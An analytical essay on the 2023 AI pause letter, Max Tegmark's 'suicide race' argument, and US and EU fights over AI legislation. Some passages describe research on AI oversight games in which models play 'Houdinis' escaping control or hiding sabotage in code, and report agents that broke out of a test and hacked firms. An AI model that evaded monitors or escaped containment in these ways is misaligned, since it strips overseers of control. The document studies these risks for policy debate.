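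Criticism continued into the summer. In June, Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, called the pause "not plausibly implementable" and said that debating human extinction was an absurd use of the public's attention. Soon after the letter came out, Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to warn about AI, but he still thought a pause made no sense, because the research would go ahead in China if it stopped in America. His objection was harder to dismiss than Gomez's because he shared FLI's fears. Tegmark answered it in September by saying that lobbyists exaggerated the Chinese threat to block regulation, and that the Chinese government had cracked down on its own technology companies more than America had because it feared losing power to one of them. He may have been right about Beijing's motives, but American laboratories still would not have known what their Chinese rivals were training.

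Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with the premise. He had signed FLI's earlier documents, which called for research and principles. In the spring of 2023 he wrote that AI researchers mostly reacted to "these prophecies of doom" by "face palming", according to Mobile World Live, and in June he called fears for humanity's survival "preposterous", Fortune (2023) reported. Both remarks were about such fears in general, not the letter. They set him apart from Altman and Pichai, who shared much of FLI's concern but turned down the pause.

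Some of the sharpest critics thought FLI was helping the companies. FLI had cited a paper by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, as evidence of the dangers. Bender answered that the harms she had written about had "never been about 'too powerful A.I.'" but about concentrated power, oppression and damage to the information people rely on. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to restrain, by making their products sound almost frighteningly capable. None of the companies endorsed the letter, though, and Altman said it was not the best way to deal with the problem. FLI replied to its critics in its FAQs that it took present harms seriously too, and that GPT-4's abilities were real whatever people called them.

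### Musk and xAI

Musk's signature did the most harm to FLI's credibility. In July 2023, less than four months after the letter, he presented xAI, which he described as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). He was setting up the company at about the time he signed. A pause that stops the leader helps a newcomer most, so it was natural to suspect that he wanted time to catch up.

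At the 2026 trial of Musk's case against OpenAI, the company's lawyer asked him why he had not disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed the letter. Musk said it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. He also testified that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). That objection would also apply to most of the industry, including xAI.

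No public evidence proves that Musk signed the letter to delay his rivals. He said in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his opinion on record. If that is true, he can't have been relying on the letter to delay them, but he also didn't expect signing it to require any sacrifice from him.

Strictly speaking, Musk did not break with the letter. Pixel Envy's *Grok This* points out that xAI launched its first model, Grok, seven months after the letter, when the proposed six-month pause would have been over, and that FLI had objected only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, which xAI did not claim Grok to be. This defence is rather legalistic, because the pause was supposed to give laboratories time to agree on shared safety rules, and Musk began competing with them before they had agreed on any.

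FLI's FAQs, written before most people had heard of xAI, largely answer the charge that the letter served Musk's interests. FLI staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. If that is accurate, Musk's business plans did not shape the demand, and his signature makes the case for a pause neither stronger nor weaker. FLI has a weaker answer to complaints about its choice of allies. Musk was its first large donor, and reporters led with his name. FLI got much of its publicity from a man who was about to do what the letter warned against, and opponents could bring him up to avoid discussing the argument.

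### The statement they did sign

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) also lists Hinton, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei and Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott as signatories. This time Musk and Wozniak did not sign. The press release pointed out that nobody from Meta had signed either.

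This sentence went further than FLI's letter in one respect, because it mentioned only extinction. The letter had listed propaganda and lost jobs along with loss of control, and had put most of its fears as questions. The heads of three leading laboratories had declined to sign the letter, but within ten weeks they signed this blunter warning.

The statement contained no deadline, threshold, accusation, or request to any particular company. An executive could sign it and still approve a larger training run without contradicting himself, which he could not have done after signing FLI's letter. By signing the letter, Altman would also have endorsed the charge that his own company had lost control of a race, in a text that used OpenAI's latest product as the level nobody should exceed.

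Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, deliberately kept the statement short. He told Meyer's newsletter that longer texts can obscure their main point and that "people might object to small details". He hoped that agreement on the danger would lead others to work out policies. Meyer thought the lack of detail suited the executives because it made their technology sound powerful and left their options open.

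Altman had complained that FLI's letter lacked technical nuance, and Meyer noted that a 22-word statement hardly had more. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because a demand that a company stop something has to specify what, while a statement of concern doesn't. But if detail had been the only obstacle, Altman could have proposed a better threshold or a better way to check compliance, and at MIT he criticised FLI's version without offering an alternative.

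The statement nevertheless helped FLI, because the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had now said in one signed sentence that AI might cause human extinction. In March, FLI had needed to piece together scattered remarks to support its claim that they acknowledged the risks. After the statement, they could hardly dismiss FLI as alarmist, and FLI could ask why they kept developing AI.

### After the letter

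No leading laboratory announced a pause. By September 2023 Google was preparing to release Gemini, its next generation of models, and OpenAI was adding image features to GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*. Aguirre wrote a year after the letter that the companies had if anything "sped up" and were making huge investments in infrastructure to train larger systems.

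OpenAI may have spent part of the six months doing roughly what FLI had asked, though for its own reasons. In April Altman said that the company was not training GPT-5, and in June that it was "nowhere close" to starting, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). OpenAI did not launch a model called GPT-5 until August 2025 (Fortune, 2025), though it released models stronger than the original GPT-4 well before then. Neither the public nor OpenAI's rivals could check Altman's statements, which is a fair reason for a laboratory to doubt that a voluntary pause would hold.

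Tegmark told Albergotti in September that he had never expected an immediate pause. He had mainly wanted to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, because worried people had kept quiet for fear of being called Luddites. Pichai had therefore read the letter correctly in March. By this standard Tegmark could call the letter a success, and he pointed to hearings in the US Senate and to polls in which most Americans wanted some kind of pause. FLI cannot take credit for all of this, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have alarmed politicians anyway. FLI also has a weak case for treating the laboratories' refusal to pause as a betrayal, since it expected them to refuse.

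In the same month, Tegmark told the *Guardian* that many of the executives he talked to privately wanted a pause but had carried on because they were stuck in a "race to the bottom" with one another. FLI had similarly written in March that it believed the laboratories would like to pause but felt pressure from competitors. This account still blamed competition rather than the executives. Tegmark's proposed remedy fits that account, since he wanted a regulator for AI, like the one that approves new drugs in America, to make every company wait until its product met the standard.

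Some evidence supports this. Pichai had described the same trap in public, and the extinction statement shows that several executives took the danger seriously. But nobody can check what they told Tegmark in private, and an executive risks little by telling a campaigner that he would love to slow down if the others would. FLI had asked for a pause that included all the key actors, which was the condition a trapped executive would need. Any of them could have answered that he would stop as soon as his rivals did, but none of the replies in the spring of 2023 contained such an offer. They may have doubted that anyone could verify a pause, or feared competitors in China, though a simpler possibility is that they wanted to go on.

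Tegmark was already less forgiving in places. He told Albergotti that everyone was driving at full speed towards a cliff in thick fog "because there's a lot of money right off the edge", much like the suicide race he later warned of. He accused corporate lobbyists of derailing regulation. The Irish Examiner's *Are tech companies jeopardising humanity's future with AI development?* quotes him on "reckless and unchecked development" that put people's lives at risk. Competition better explains why a company keeps training larger models than why it would lobby against a law that would slow all its competitors too.

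By the first anniversary of the letter, FLI had largely given up the gentler explanation. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) wrote that the companies "are placing profit above people" and that over the past year the leading developers had revealed "beyond all doubt" that they cared most about speed and their own competitive advantage. He still wrote of the "haste and competitiveness" of a handful of companies, but he now treated the race as something they had chosen. He addressed his demands to lawmakers, writing that "safety and responsibility will have to be imposed from the outside."

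## The argument that companies are in a suicide race

If Aguirre was right about the companies' motives, appeals to conscience were unlikely to stop them, and FLI needed an argument that would persuade a selfish competitor. Tegmark had already argued that the race to AGI was a "suicide race", because the winner would lose control of the machine and suffer along with everyone else.

He was using the phrase by March 2023, in a podcast recorded a few hours before FLI published the pause letter. He thought enough public pressure could make every country see that an AI out of control was bad for all of them. In November 2024 he used the phrase at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. According to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*, he told the audience that "whoever gets AGI first is going to lose control to this future machine species". Nextgov's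 *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) quotes him borrowing a line that same month from the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a military computer learns that "the only winning move is not to play".

The pause letter had addressed laboratories, but by late 2024 Tegmark was mostly talking about the United States and China. The reasoning is the same for companies and countries, except that a government can order its own companies to stop, which no company can do to its rivals. In Lisbon he predicted that Washington and Beijing would each set safety standards for AI for their own reasons, as they had for medicines and aircraft. They would then push everyone else into a treaty banning AGI until someone had worked out how to control it.

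The American part of that forecast had not come true by July 2026. President Trump said he was "looking at controls" but did not want to restrict the companies and come second to China. He also said that "whoever wins with AI is going to win". In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark replied that whoever built superintelligence first "will lose and take the rest of the world with them".

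### The case against the "entente"

Tegmark made the argument at greatest length in October 2024, in reply to a strategy that Dario Amodei had defended. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in powerful AI by "scaling quickly", securing its supply of chips and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and would share the benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped its rivals would eventually find it better to join than to compete. He and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, called this strategy an "entente".

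In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), named after a slang word for false hope, Tegmark argues that if the West races to build AGI, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He thinks AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so it would take power from the winner's government as well as the loser's. Even a competitor that cares only about its own power or profit should therefore stay out. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both lose as soon as either one finishes.

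The conclusion depends heavily on the claim about control, but not on thinking America and China morally equal or on caring about humanity at large. Tegmark supported the claim by pointing out that forecasts of AGI had moved decades closer while the control problem had "no end in sight". He wrote that most of the work companies called alignment trained language models not to say harmful things, rather than not to want them. He compared this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, and thought that research on controlling such combinations had barely begun. Tegmark had argued in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023) that none of this requires malice.

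Tegmark challenged readers to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He wrote that he would call any company's claim to have a secret plan a lie, because a company that lost the race would much prefer its rival's AGI to be under control. This is a fair point about what a company that fears extinction ought to do, but a company might keep an unfinished plan secret for ordinary reasons, for example because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product.

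Several readers on LessWrong, where the essay appeared, took up the challenge. One, writing as Noosphere89, proposed training a system on large collections of examples of human values before it became capable enough to deceive its testers. Another wanted to build an AGI that mainly follows instructions and then use it to help align its successors. Tegmark replied to Noosphere89 that the plan contained no proofs and no numerical limit on the risk. He thought both were essential for a mind that might look for weaknesses in its own safeguards. Noosphere89 doubted that anyone could give a formal proof for AGI and preferred to layer several imperfect safeguards.

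Tegmark was right that nobody had shown how to guarantee control. That is a strong reason not to build AGI yet, but it does not mean that control would fail. Whether the race is suicidal depends on how likely control is to fail and on what each competitor expects the others to do.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, two companies can each race or hold back. A company that wins alone and keeps control of its AGI gains 10, and the other loses 5. If both race and the winner keeps control, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 2.5. If both hold back, each gets 4 from the AI tools it already controls. If either company loses control of its AGI, both get −100.

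If the rival holds back and the company races with a risk *p* of losing control, the company's expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. Once *p* exceeds about 5.5%, that is less than 4, the payoff if both hold back, so even a completely selfish company should not race. Tegmark thinks the risk is far higher than that.

The answer changes if the rival races anyway. By holding back, the company avoids none of the danger and gives up its chance of winning. If joining adds no risk, it improves the company's expected result by 7.5(1 − *p*), which is more than zero unless disaster is certain. With a 30% risk whenever anyone races, the company's expected results are:

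| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Company holds back | 4 | −33.5 |
| Company races | −23 | −28.25 |

Above a risk of about 5.5%, two outcomes are stable. Either both companies hold back, or both race and end up far worse off. Each prefers to do what it expects the other to do, so an agreement mainly needs to give each side good evidence that the other has stopped. Below that level, a company gains by racing even when its rival has stopped, so an agreement would need strong penalties for cheating.

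Tegmark told Noosphere89 that he had "yet to hear" a version of the argument from Chinese competition that made sense to someone who believed in the suicide race. The right-hand column of the table gives one. Another reader made the same point without numbers, writing that America could rationally race despite a high risk of disaster if it was confident that China would race regardless.

A reader, Akash, asked Tegmark whether he would ever support the entente if China plainly refused to cooperate. Tegmark replied that either country could stop without an agreement. He said the American government and the Chinese Communist Party would each forbid uncontrollable AGI at home, because neither wants to lose power to a machine built by one of its own companies.

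That reply works only if a country's own project makes disaster more likely. Suppose the rival alone creates a 30% risk of disaster, so that holding back is worth −33.5. Joining is then worse than holding back if it raises the total risk above about 35%. If the rival's risk is already 90%, an increase of less than one percentage point makes joining the worse choice. The more dangerous AGI is, the less extra risk it takes to make staying out the better option for a new competitor.

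It might add that much in two ways. Competition could make everyone cut corners, as Tegmark expects. Or several companies could each finish an AGI, and any of them could go wrong. If two projects' AGIs each had an independent 30% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one did would be 51%, and joining would be a bad bet. With these payoffs and equal, independent risks, joining becomes a bad bet once each project's risk exceeds about 7.3%.

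But the risks may not be independent. If control fails because nobody has solved the underlying problem, both projects would probably fail for the same reason, and the second would add little risk. The same is true if the first AGI ends the race before anyone else finishes. To support his claim, Tegmark therefore needs either a way for competitors to stop together or evidence that each additional racer makes disaster more likely. He plausibly suggests that additional racers increase the risk through corner-cutting, but he doesn't measure by how much.

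The payoffs are also open to dispute. Noosphere89 suspected that Amodei feared permanent authoritarian rule much more than loss of control. Changing the loser's payoff from −5 to −50 would represent that fear. If the other assumptions stay the same and a rival is already creating a 30% risk, joining is then the better choice until the total risk passes about 56%. Tegmark answered that even someone who feared dictatorship more than extinction should stick to AI that people can control, which would leave America and China deterring each other much as they do now. That outcome is better for both, but one side can't produce it alone if the other is really trying to build AGI.

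### The Compton constant

Tegmark wanted AI companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. He called this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Compton and his colleagues supposedly estimated the chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and went ahead because it was so small. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and puts the estimate below 3 in 100,000, while News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* gives odds of slightly less than one in three million.

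The 2025 paper, which Tegmark wrote with three of his MIT students, proposes a way to approach the calculation. It is about scalable oversight, in which weaker, trusted AI systems supervise stronger, untrusted ones. Several laboratories hope to control superintelligence this way. Engels and colleagues treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to escape it.

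They had language models play many such games and gave each model two Elo ratings, like those of chess players, one for its skill as a Guard and one for its skill as a Houdini. If a Guard is rated *G* and its Houdini *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)). A Guard rated 400 points below its Houdini wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better.

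They expected skill at any game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model played perfectly. They found this pattern in a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total and try to reach 21 first. They then turned to four games meant to resemble oversight.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
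|---|---|---:|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden sabotage in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

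These estimates assume the Guard can close the gap in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next stage, and so on. Smaller steps are easier to supervise, but every step has to succeed. Five steps with a 90% chance of success each would all succeed only about 59% of the time. For each game, Engels and colleagues calculated the number of steps that gave the best overall chance. They never ran such a chain, and the estimates are based on lines fitted to single games.

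Some of the results are more encouraging than the table. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped Guards more than Houdinis. In Backdoor Code it helped Houdinis more, but mainly because stronger models were better at writing sabotage that worked, not better at hiding it. The paper suggests choosing forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from greater ability. This advice would be of little use if attempts to control advanced AI were certain to fail.

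Role-playing an escape is also very different from carrying one out, as Engels and colleagues admit. The researchers told the models to behave deceptively, and in Wargames another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes their work only as a study of how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap between overseer and model.

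The paper gives no value for the Compton constant. It expresses the hope that more realistic tests will eventually supply one, and notes that existing opinions differ widely. Hinton considers the risk so high that loss of control is the default outcome, Amodei has put the risk at 10% to 20%, and LeCun thinks it is negligible.

Tegmark's own figure is at the top of that range. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reported that he had carried out "similar calculations" and found a 90% likelihood that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity. That is close to the Guards' failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames, but those rates are for simple games at one chosen gap in ability and would change with a different gap. The 90% is better understood as Tegmark's personal judgement. When a debate host asked him in late 2025 for his probability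 of doom, his answer assumed that AI would continue to have no regulator like the one for medicines.

His opponent in that debate was Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy. Ball gave 0.01%. He later said he had made the number up on the spot because he did not take the concept seriously, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Neither man based his number on the kind of calculation Tegmark wanted from the companies.

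The main weakness in Tegmark's demand is that nobody has a theory that predicts how a superintelligence would behave. Compton's colleagues could work from what physicists knew about fusion, but a company told to calculate its Compton constant today would probably produce a guess that looked more precise than it was. The demand still has some value, because publishing the reasoning behind the number would expose a company's assumptions to outsiders. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", Tegmark said. He also hoped that if several companies agreed on a method, their agreement would create political pressure for safety rules.

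Engels and colleagues pointed out that even a small risk adds up if companies take it repeatedly. If each new generation of AI had a 10% chance of permanently escaping control, and a new one appeared every year, people would have about an even chance of still being in control after six and a half years. At Tegmark's 90%, they would probably lose control with the first generation.

### "Someone will build it"

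The laboratories' best reply accepts most of Tegmark's fears but holds that, if AGI is coming whatever any one company does, the world is safer with the most careful developers in front. Tegmark himself has summarised this position as the belief that superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better for one's own company to build it. Amodei's entente applies the same reasoning to countries. The position is common among people who worry about AI. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, an EA Forum post that takes Tegmark's side, concluded "with dismay" that most of the effective altruism movement held it.

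In the worked example, the reply amounts to a claim that a careful company lowers the total risk by joining the race. Suppose the rival would lose control 30% of the time and the careful company only 10%. If each has an even chance of winning, joining is worth about −17 to the careful company, compared with −33.5 for staying out, which would let the more reckless rival win.

There are other reasons to want a careful developer in the lead. One reader of *The Hopium Wars* asked whether a large lead might give a developer room to slow down before the most dangerous steps and make a weaker rival more willing to accept a deal. Ball added that nobody can learn whether superintelligence is safe by speculation alone. Researchers would have to build large parts of it and test them under restrictions. He thought a ban that allowed only one approved group to do this could create a dangerous monopoly.

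This reply is strong when a company is more careful than its rivals and stays that way under pressure, but a race makes both less likely. To stay in front, the careful company has to move about as fast as its rivals, and each of its advances gives them a reason to hurry. If competition raised the careful company's risk from 10% to 25% and its rival's from 30% to 50%, joining would be worth −35, slightly worse than staying out.

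Almost any founder can also believe that he is the careful one, as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have done. A company that joins the race because it expects someone else to build AGI anyway makes that prediction a little more likely to come true.

Tegmark denies that AGI is inevitable. He has compared it to human cloning and biological weapons, which governments have banned. Those bans show that countries can refuse a feasible technology, but neither technology offered anything like the profits or military power that people expect from AGI. One of his readers thought falling costs would be a greater obstacle to a ban, because within about ten years a dangerous system might run on private servers and then on home computers, and enforcement would require surveillance that no government could sustain.

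Ball also trusted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google not to release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the American government. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that experimental agents had broken out of a supposedly controlled test and hacked several firms, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident weakened Ball's reassurance because OpenAI had not released these agents, so a decision to hold them back would not have prevented it.

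Tegmark called the incident a "canary in the coal mine" and agreed that it had caused no enormous harm. It shows that a leading laboratory's containment can fail during testing, which matters a good deal if testing is the reason for building the system, but not that people would be unable to stop such agents permanently. Tegmark usually argues by analogy with a zoo, where the animals are in cages and the people are not because the cleverer species tends to dominate. This analogy has a similar gap, because the animals did not design or train the people.

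The companies' reply is most convincing when only one company would stop. If one careful developer gave up while the others continued, it would lose its influence and might not make anyone safer. The reply is much weaker against a rule that binds every developer, since a careful company should prefer 4 to −17. Amodei, who called in 2026 for the industry to slow down, seems to accept at least part of this.

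### From trapped executives to replacing humans

The suicide race argument fits Tegmark's 2023 description of executives as trapped, because trapped competitors have the most to gain from an agreement to stop. By October 2024 he was harsher, comparing AI companies to sellers of tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol who had played down the dangers of their products. In the comments on his essay, he blamed a "disinformation campaign" for persuading governments that AGI would be controllable.

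Tegmark still distinguished the companies from what he called a "small but interesting" school of thought that would welcome machines replacing people. His examples were Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc, a movement for faster technological progress. Neither ran a leading AI laboratory, and Tegmark wrote that he respected them as intellectuals. One reader thought Tegmark had been unfair even to Verdon, and interpreted Verdon's writings to mean that people would survive or that machines would carry on their values.

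The language became harsher within weeks. In November 2024, Nextgov quoted Tegmark as promising to fight for his one-year-old son's future "even if some digital eugenics dude feels that his robots are somehow more worthy". By July 2026 he was applying the charge to the heads of the companies. Democracy Now! summarised his view as the claim that Silicon Valley's leaders sought to "replace humans". As evidence, he cited a blog post in which he said Altman had written that humans would be the first species to create its own successor.

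That is weak evidence for a serious accusation. Altman's line, as Tegmark paraphrased it, is a prediction, and someone can predict a successor species without wanting to be replaced by it. In the same interview, Tegmark also used "replace" in a more ordinary sense, saying that companies want robots with arms and legs so that they can replace all human workers and keep the wages. He has much better grounds for this claim, because OpenAI's stated goal, as he noted in 2024, is close to automating nearly all economically valuable work. But a company with that goal need not want AI to replace humans as a species.

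The executives signed the 2023 extinction statement, as Tegmark himself mentioned to Time. That also counts against the harsher charge, because people who looked forward to human extinction would have little reason to warn the public about it.

The accusation also undermines the argument from self-interest, which is that a suicide race should deter a selfish executive because he would lose as much as everyone else. Someone who wanted machines to inherit the Earth would not count losing control as a loss, so no estimate of the risk would deter him. He would also have a strong reason to fight a law that stopped the race.

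## Fights with the companies over legislation, 2021 to 2026

An executive who feels trapped by competition should want a law that binds every developer, so the companies' behaviour towards lawmakers is better evidence of their motives than what they told Tegmark in private. That evidence needs careful interpretation, because a company can oppose a badly written bill and still want a better one.

Much of the fighting was about whether the law should regulate AI models or only their uses. A rule about uses, such as one covering employers who screen job applicants with AI, puts most of the duties on the developer's customers, which suits the developer. But such a rule would do little about loss of control, since a dangerous system could escape during testing, before any customer used it. FLI has therefore pushed for rules on the models themselves.

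### The EU AI Act

When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by intended purpose and placed the heaviest duties on "high-risk" purposes such as hiring and policing. A general-purpose model, which can write an advert or assess a loan application, has no single intended purpose, so it fitted the scheme badly. FLI asked for the Act to cover such models. In November a draft from Slovenia, which then chaired the talks among member states, largely left these models out.

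The big American companies also wanted light duties for the developers of these models. They did not oppose the Act as a whole, but they wanted it to bind mainly their customers. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials the year before that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. Google and Microsoft had argued that the strictest duties belonged with whoever applied a model to a high-risk purpose. This had some merit, because a hospital knows far better than OpenAI how its doctors use a chatbot. But the hospital can't retrain the model or find out what it learned in training, so under their proposal nobody would be responsible for faults in the model itself.

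In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy went further and proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, had lobbied for lighter rules. In December the negotiators agreed on binding rules. Under the final Act, developers must document their general-purpose models, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act adopted the principle FLI had argued for in 2021, though the release of ChatGPT during the negotiations probably influenced more legislators than FLI did.

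In July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign a voluntary code of practice for showing that they complied with the EU's AI Act, but Meta refused.

### SB 1047

Tegmark cited Europe as an example to follow in May 2024, when a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer published a roadmap for federal AI policy. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark (2024) praised the roadmap as a step towards reining in an arms race "driven by corporate profits, not what's best for people around the world". He described the companies as "locked in an accelerating race", much as he had described their executives as trapped the year before, but he also warned lawmakers about "Big Tech recklessness".

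Senate Bill 1047, the bill that really set FLI against the companies, was already before California's legislature. Introduced by the state senator Scott Wiener, it applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, take reasonable care to prevent such harm, hire outside auditors and keep the means to shut the models down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules. After amendments, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The bill's backers included FLI, its donor Vitalik Buterin, Hinton, Bengio and the Center for AI Safety.

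Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision.

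In July Anthropic asked the legislature to drop the bill's planned new agency and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. The legislature made many of the changes, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Musk called it a "tough call" and said that California should probably pass the bill. His support is somewhat surprising, because xAI was training models large enough for the bill to affect it.

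The best argument against the bill was that it might have led cautious companies to stop releasing their best open models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer can't recall a downloaded model or see what people do with it. The amended bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, but the developer could still have been responsible for a copy that someone else had cheaply modified. Meta, the largest American company releasing open models, complained that the bill would endanger those that start-ups and small businesses relied on. Very few start-ups could spend $100 million on training, so the bill would hardly have affected them directly, but many of them built products on models that Meta gave away.

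According to Fortune (2024), Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist whose start-up had raised $230 million, similarly wrote that the bill was well-intended but would harm American innovation. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system and ignored whether anyone was using that system in a high-risk setting. The companies had argued something similar in Brussels. GZERO Media reported that he also thought the bill could give people a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out as dangerous as the expensive ones. That was a reasonable technical objection to a threshold based on cost, but an odd reason for having no rules at all on the expensive models, whose dangers he did not deny.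 The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes Wiener calling the veto a "missed opportunity".

FLI blamed the companies for the veto of California's SB 1047. Its newsletter ran the headline *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech*. In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, Aguirre (2024) wrote that the only reasonable interpretation of the companies' "furious lobbying" was that they believed they "should play by their own rules and be accountable to no one". The statement also accused the industry, and its "representatives in academia", of making "easily falsifiable claims", often with "clear financial and personal incentives".

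The evidence does not support such a broad charge. Anthropic had lobbied hard for changes and then accepted the result, which a company that wanted no accountability would not have done. Altman had asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, so OpenAI could at least claim to prefer federal rules. Li's investors gave her a motive to oppose the bill, but that has no bearing on whether she was right about open models.

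Aguirre's argument about broken promises was stronger. He wrote that the bill "simply aimed" to hold the largest companies to voluntary commitments they had already made, such as basic safety testing. A company that promises to test its models has not agreed that California may sue it over the results, so opposing the bill did not strictly break a promise. But if nobody can enforce the promise, the company alone decides what it means, so FLI was right to want more than a voluntary commitment.

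### State laws and a federal override

Wiener then introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It focused on transparency rather than liability, which had been the focus of SB 1047 (Fortune, 2025). It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the tech industry's lobbying had weakened the bill.

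Sen. Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law and create "a level playing field". Aguirre had said nearly the same about SB 1047, but it was much truer of SB 53, so the companies' response to SB 53 was a better test of his charge. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI opposed it, and asked California to count a developer as compliant if it had signed up to the European code or to a safety agreement with the federal government. OpenAI's position on SB 53 looks worse than its position on SB 1047, because SB 53 required little that OpenAI had not already promised, although OpenAI was still offering to follow other rules.

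FLI welcomed the weaker law. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, Kleinman (2025) called it "vital legislation" and applauded Newsom, whom FLI had accused a year earlier of caving in.

By then the companies and their allies were trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. Attempts at preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter, failed twice in Congress in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add one to a defence bill also failed. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes both attempts. FLI alerted its subscribers to the second in *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025).

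In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and that the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court ruled. Musk, who owns xAI, had backed a strict safety bill in another state, so he does not seem to oppose all regulation.

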